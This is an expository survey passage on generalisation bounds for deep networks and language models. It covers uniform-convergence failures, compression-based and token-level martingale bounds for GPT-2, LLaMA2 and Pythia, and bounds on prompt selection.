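The choice of optimiser can affect a norm-based bound as much as the amount of data does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every route from input to output. With gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it fluctuated near 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that rate, it was again 10⁵ to 10⁶ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error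 was nearly the same in all three cases, so a bound containing this norm has the right scaling with one optimiser but not with another.

Zhang and Louis found a different fault in a bound that is less sensitive to training settings. It gave almost identical values for handwritten digits, clothing and colour photographs, although the photographs are much harder to classify. A measure based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set ranked the three datasets correctly. This probability depends on which functions the architecture favours before training, so it is closely related to inductive bias. But the measure ignores the trained weights, so it can't reflect anything the network learns beyond that initial bias.

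The reply is better supported for attention's most distinctive prediction, which is slow growth with sequence length. Experiments on the AND and on the majority of nine bits are consistent with this prediction, although they cannot distinguish log T from similar growth rates.

### A classifier that defeats every uniform bound

Replacing the norms with a better description of the functions that training reaches may not fix the bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed examples, the simplest of which is a linear classifier, where no such description can.

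Each input has a short part that reveals its label y = ±1 and a long part that is pure noise. The short part is 2y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise consists of D independent Gaussian numbers with variance 32/D, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step on m examples. Its weights on the short part are then 2m·u, and its weights on the noise are the sum of the m training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. Now multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive number means a correct answer:

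| Input | Contribution of the short part | Contribution of the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | random, typical size 32√(m/D) | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise multiplied by −1 | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

With D = 1,000m, the random term has a typical size of 1, and the classifier gets fewer than one in 20,000 new examples wrong. It gets every training example right but every flipped training example wrong.

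Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the flipped training set is exactly as likely to occur as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction δ of possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its flipped partner both remain. The classifier trained on the first has an error of 1 on the second and close to 0 on new data, so the bound must be close to 1. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns and that generalise well.

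Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a wide two-layer ReLU network that learned to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of the moved points, even though its error on new points fell like 1/√m.

The covering bounds for attention are uniform bounds of this type, but the argument proves only that uniform convergence can fail, not that it does for transformers. It applies to two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and nearly all existing techniques give bounds of this kind. It also assumes training without explicit regularisation, so weight decay might restore a useful bound.

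The example also suggests a way to get a small bound, which is to set the noise weights to zero. The resulting classifier has few parameters and makes nearly the same predictions. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that successful bounds for compressed networks work because compression removes such noise.

### Limits on any formula that ignores the task

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked more broadly whether any formula computed from the training set and the trained function can come close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

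Suppose a class of functions can label 100 images in every possible way, and an algorithm trained on the labels of 50 of them returns a function h that fits those labels. This could happen in two ways. In the first, h is the true labelling and the algorithm returns h whenever h fits, so the true error is 0. In the second, the true labels are random and the algorithm picked h at random from all functions that fit, so h is wrong on about half of the 50 unseen images, an error of about 25% over all 100. The formula has the same inputs in both cases, h and the 50 labels, so it must give the same estimate. The best single estimate is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in either case.

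The general theorem uses the VC dimension d, the counterpart of the pseudo-dimension for functions with yes/no outputs. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, every such formula is off by at least about 1/8 for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

Making the bound depend on the learning algorithm helps only in part. Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns one part of a rich class well, its error cannot be easy to estimate on every distribution. One of their examples is parity. Suppose a learner that prefers sparse parities sees 30 labelled strings of 40 bits, and a sparse parity fits them all. By linear algebra, at least 1,024 parities fit, and most of them are not sparse. The learner's error is 0 if the target is the sparse one and 1/2 if it is any of the others, and the 30 examples are consistent with both cases. A tight guarantee for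 a learner of sparse functions therefore has to assume that the target is sparse.

Gastpar and colleagues accept that others may read their results differently. A bound need not be tight for every distribution to be useful for a particular one, and their theorems concern training sets that are too small to determine the function. The training sets of language models are that small if one counts documents, since the models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, but not if one counts tokens. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), the best division of a computing budget between model size and data gives about 20 training tokens per parameter.

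### Counting the bits of a compressed model

The union bound for N functions gave each of them the same share δ/N of the allowed failure probability. It also works with unequal shares. Before seeing the data, assign every function h a number P(h) so that all these numbers add up to at most 1, and allow h a failure probability of δ·P(h). If the loss varies within a range of width Δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ every h satisfies

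risk − empirical risk ≤ Δ · √( (log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

Suppose we fix a file format for models, and let C(h) be the number of bits in the file for h. If we choose P(h) close to 2^(−C(h)), then log(1/P(h)) is at most C(h)·log 2 + 2 log C(h). We measure C(h) after training, so a model that compresses well gets a small bound even if others in the class do not compress at all. A covering bound instead has the same complexity term for every function in the class. The drawback of the compression bound is that attention does not appear explicitly in it, so a recurrent network with the same file size and training loss would get the same bound.

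*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, used this method to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. A language model's usual loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and it has no maximum. To limit it, Lotfi and colleagues mix the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing over the vocabulary of V tokens, rather than use the network's Lipschitz constant, which grows exponentially with the number of layers. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and α = 0.01, the loss can never exceed 22.3 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits per token. They call a bound vacuous if it is no better than the loss from uniform guessing, which is log₂ V = 15.62 bits.

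They treated whole documents as the independent examples, so the compressed model has to be very small. With Δ = 22.3, a gap of 2 bits allows one bit of model per 43 documents. To make the model that small, they started from random weights and trained only low-rank changes to some of the matrices, computing those changes from a much shorter vector through a fixed random projection. Anyone with the random seed can rebuild the model from the short vector, so only that vector counts towards the file size.

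For GPT-2 small this gave a bound of 12.12 bits, and for an 849-million-parameter version it gave 12.01. The same calculation for the uncompressed GPT-2 small gives 70.76. But the compressed model has a loss of 10.53 bits on held-out text, against 4.35 for the uncompressed model, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The bound does respond to the data, as Zhang and Louis ask. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on the share of wrong top guesses became vacuous.

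### Text whose tokens are not independent

OpenWebText's 9 billion tokens would allow about 210 million bits for the same 2-bit gap, or 1.7 bits for every weight in GPT-2 small. The obstacle is that Hoeffding's inequality needs independent examples, and each token in a text depends on the ones before it. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues removed the obstacle in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). For a fixed model, the argument runs as follows:

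1. Read the text from left to right, so that at token i the whole preceding context is known.
2. Compare the model's loss on the actual token with its expected loss if nature drew that token again in the same context.
3. The difference is zero on average, whatever the earlier tokens were.

A running sum of such differences is a martingale. Azuma's inequality bounds it just as Hoeffding's bounds a sum of independent terms, and the weighted union bound extends the result to all models at once. The text may be many documents joined together, as long as the model cannot attend across the markers between documents.

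Replacing the independence assumption narrows what the bound covers. The bound limits the model's average loss on new next tokens drawn for the fixed contexts of the evaluation text, but does not directly limit the loss on a new document. In the extreme case where every context allows only one next token, redrawing the tokens gives the same text, so a model that had stored it word for word would have a perfect score. Lotfi and colleagues respond that next tokens in real text are far from determined. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a correlation of 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation is weak support, because larger models in one family do better on nearly every measure.

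The gain in numbers is large. Simply rounding the weights of a trained model to a few bits now suffices:

| Model | Examples counted | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ordinary weights | documents | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, trained in compressed form | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 small, rounded after training | tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
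| LLaMA2-13B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2 bits per weight | tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

Lotfi and colleagues evaluated Meta's LLaMA2 language models, released in 2023, on the Amber dataset. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes about 140 billion bits, ten times as many as the smallest, or about 0.12 bits per token of Amber. Its lower training loss does not make up for the extra bits.

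Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 small that could see only the last few tokens, and computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of counts. With one token of context, the Markov chain had the better bound, at 10.5 bits against 11.1 for GPT-2. With four tokens, the chain's table was so large that its bound rose to 22.4 bits, while GPT-2's fell to 7.9. Extending GPT-2's context from four tokens to 1,024 improved its bound only to 7.6 bits. Nearly all of the performance the bound guarantees therefore comes from the last few tokens, with very little from the selection of distant tokens that sparse variable creation describes.

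### A bound for models that grow with their data

In the bounds from Azuma's inequality the gap depends on the square root of the number of bits per token. Finzi and colleagues replaced the inequality with one that takes account of how much the loss varies, and their main term is proportional to the number of bits per token itself. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter, let c = (N/D)·b·log 2, and measure the loss in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Up to a negligible term, the compressed and smoothed model satisfies

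risk ≤ training loss + c·log V + Σ√c + √(2c) + rounding loss.

Here Σ measures how far the loss on each token typically is from its expected value under the model's own predictions, √(2c) accounts for the loss added by mixing in uniform guesses, and the rounding loss is the extra training loss from storing each weight in b bits. Finzi and colleagues give a typical case with 20 tokens per parameter, b = 3 and V = 50,000, so c is about 1/9. The four added terms are then 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, which add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2. Uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11. With the square-root rate, the first term alone would be at least 2.6.

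They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data and intermediate versions. Larger models had smaller values of Σ and lost less from rounding, so the bound improved with size, as the actual loss does. However, the bound's two largest terms stay constant as long as b and the ratio of parameters to tokens do.

To show that these terms should shrink too, Finzi and colleagues estimated how much information a model takes from its data. In their method, a sender transmits the training text to a receiver who has the same untrained model. Both train on each token as it arrives, and the sender encodes the next token using the model's current predictions, so the receiver ends up with both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the text with the finished model, estimates the information in the model. For Pythia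 this grew roughly like 6 × 10⁵·√N bits, where N is the number of parameters. This exceeds 4 bits per parameter for small models and falls below it at around 20 billion parameters, more than any Pythia model has, so the improvement is an extrapolation. The subtraction also doesn't prove a bound on the information, and the argument doesn't explain the shape of the training curve it relies on. Like the token bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, it concerns new tokens in old contexts.

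*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a learned dictionary of the model's internal states, which are fewer than the weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, barely better than guessing and about twice the token-level figure above. With 32,000 samples, the bound is a vacuous 20.11 bits. For Gemma-2B, a larger model from Google, the bound is 13.60 bits, against 17.97 for guessing.

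*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) keeps the weights fixed and bounds the generalisation gap from choosing a prompt. There are about e²¹⁶ possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. With 1,000 examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, the plain union bound on the gap is about 0.33, but with 100 examples it exceeds 1. Giving prompts that read like ordinary language a higher prior probability P(h) tightens the bound for them, so it can stay useful with little data.
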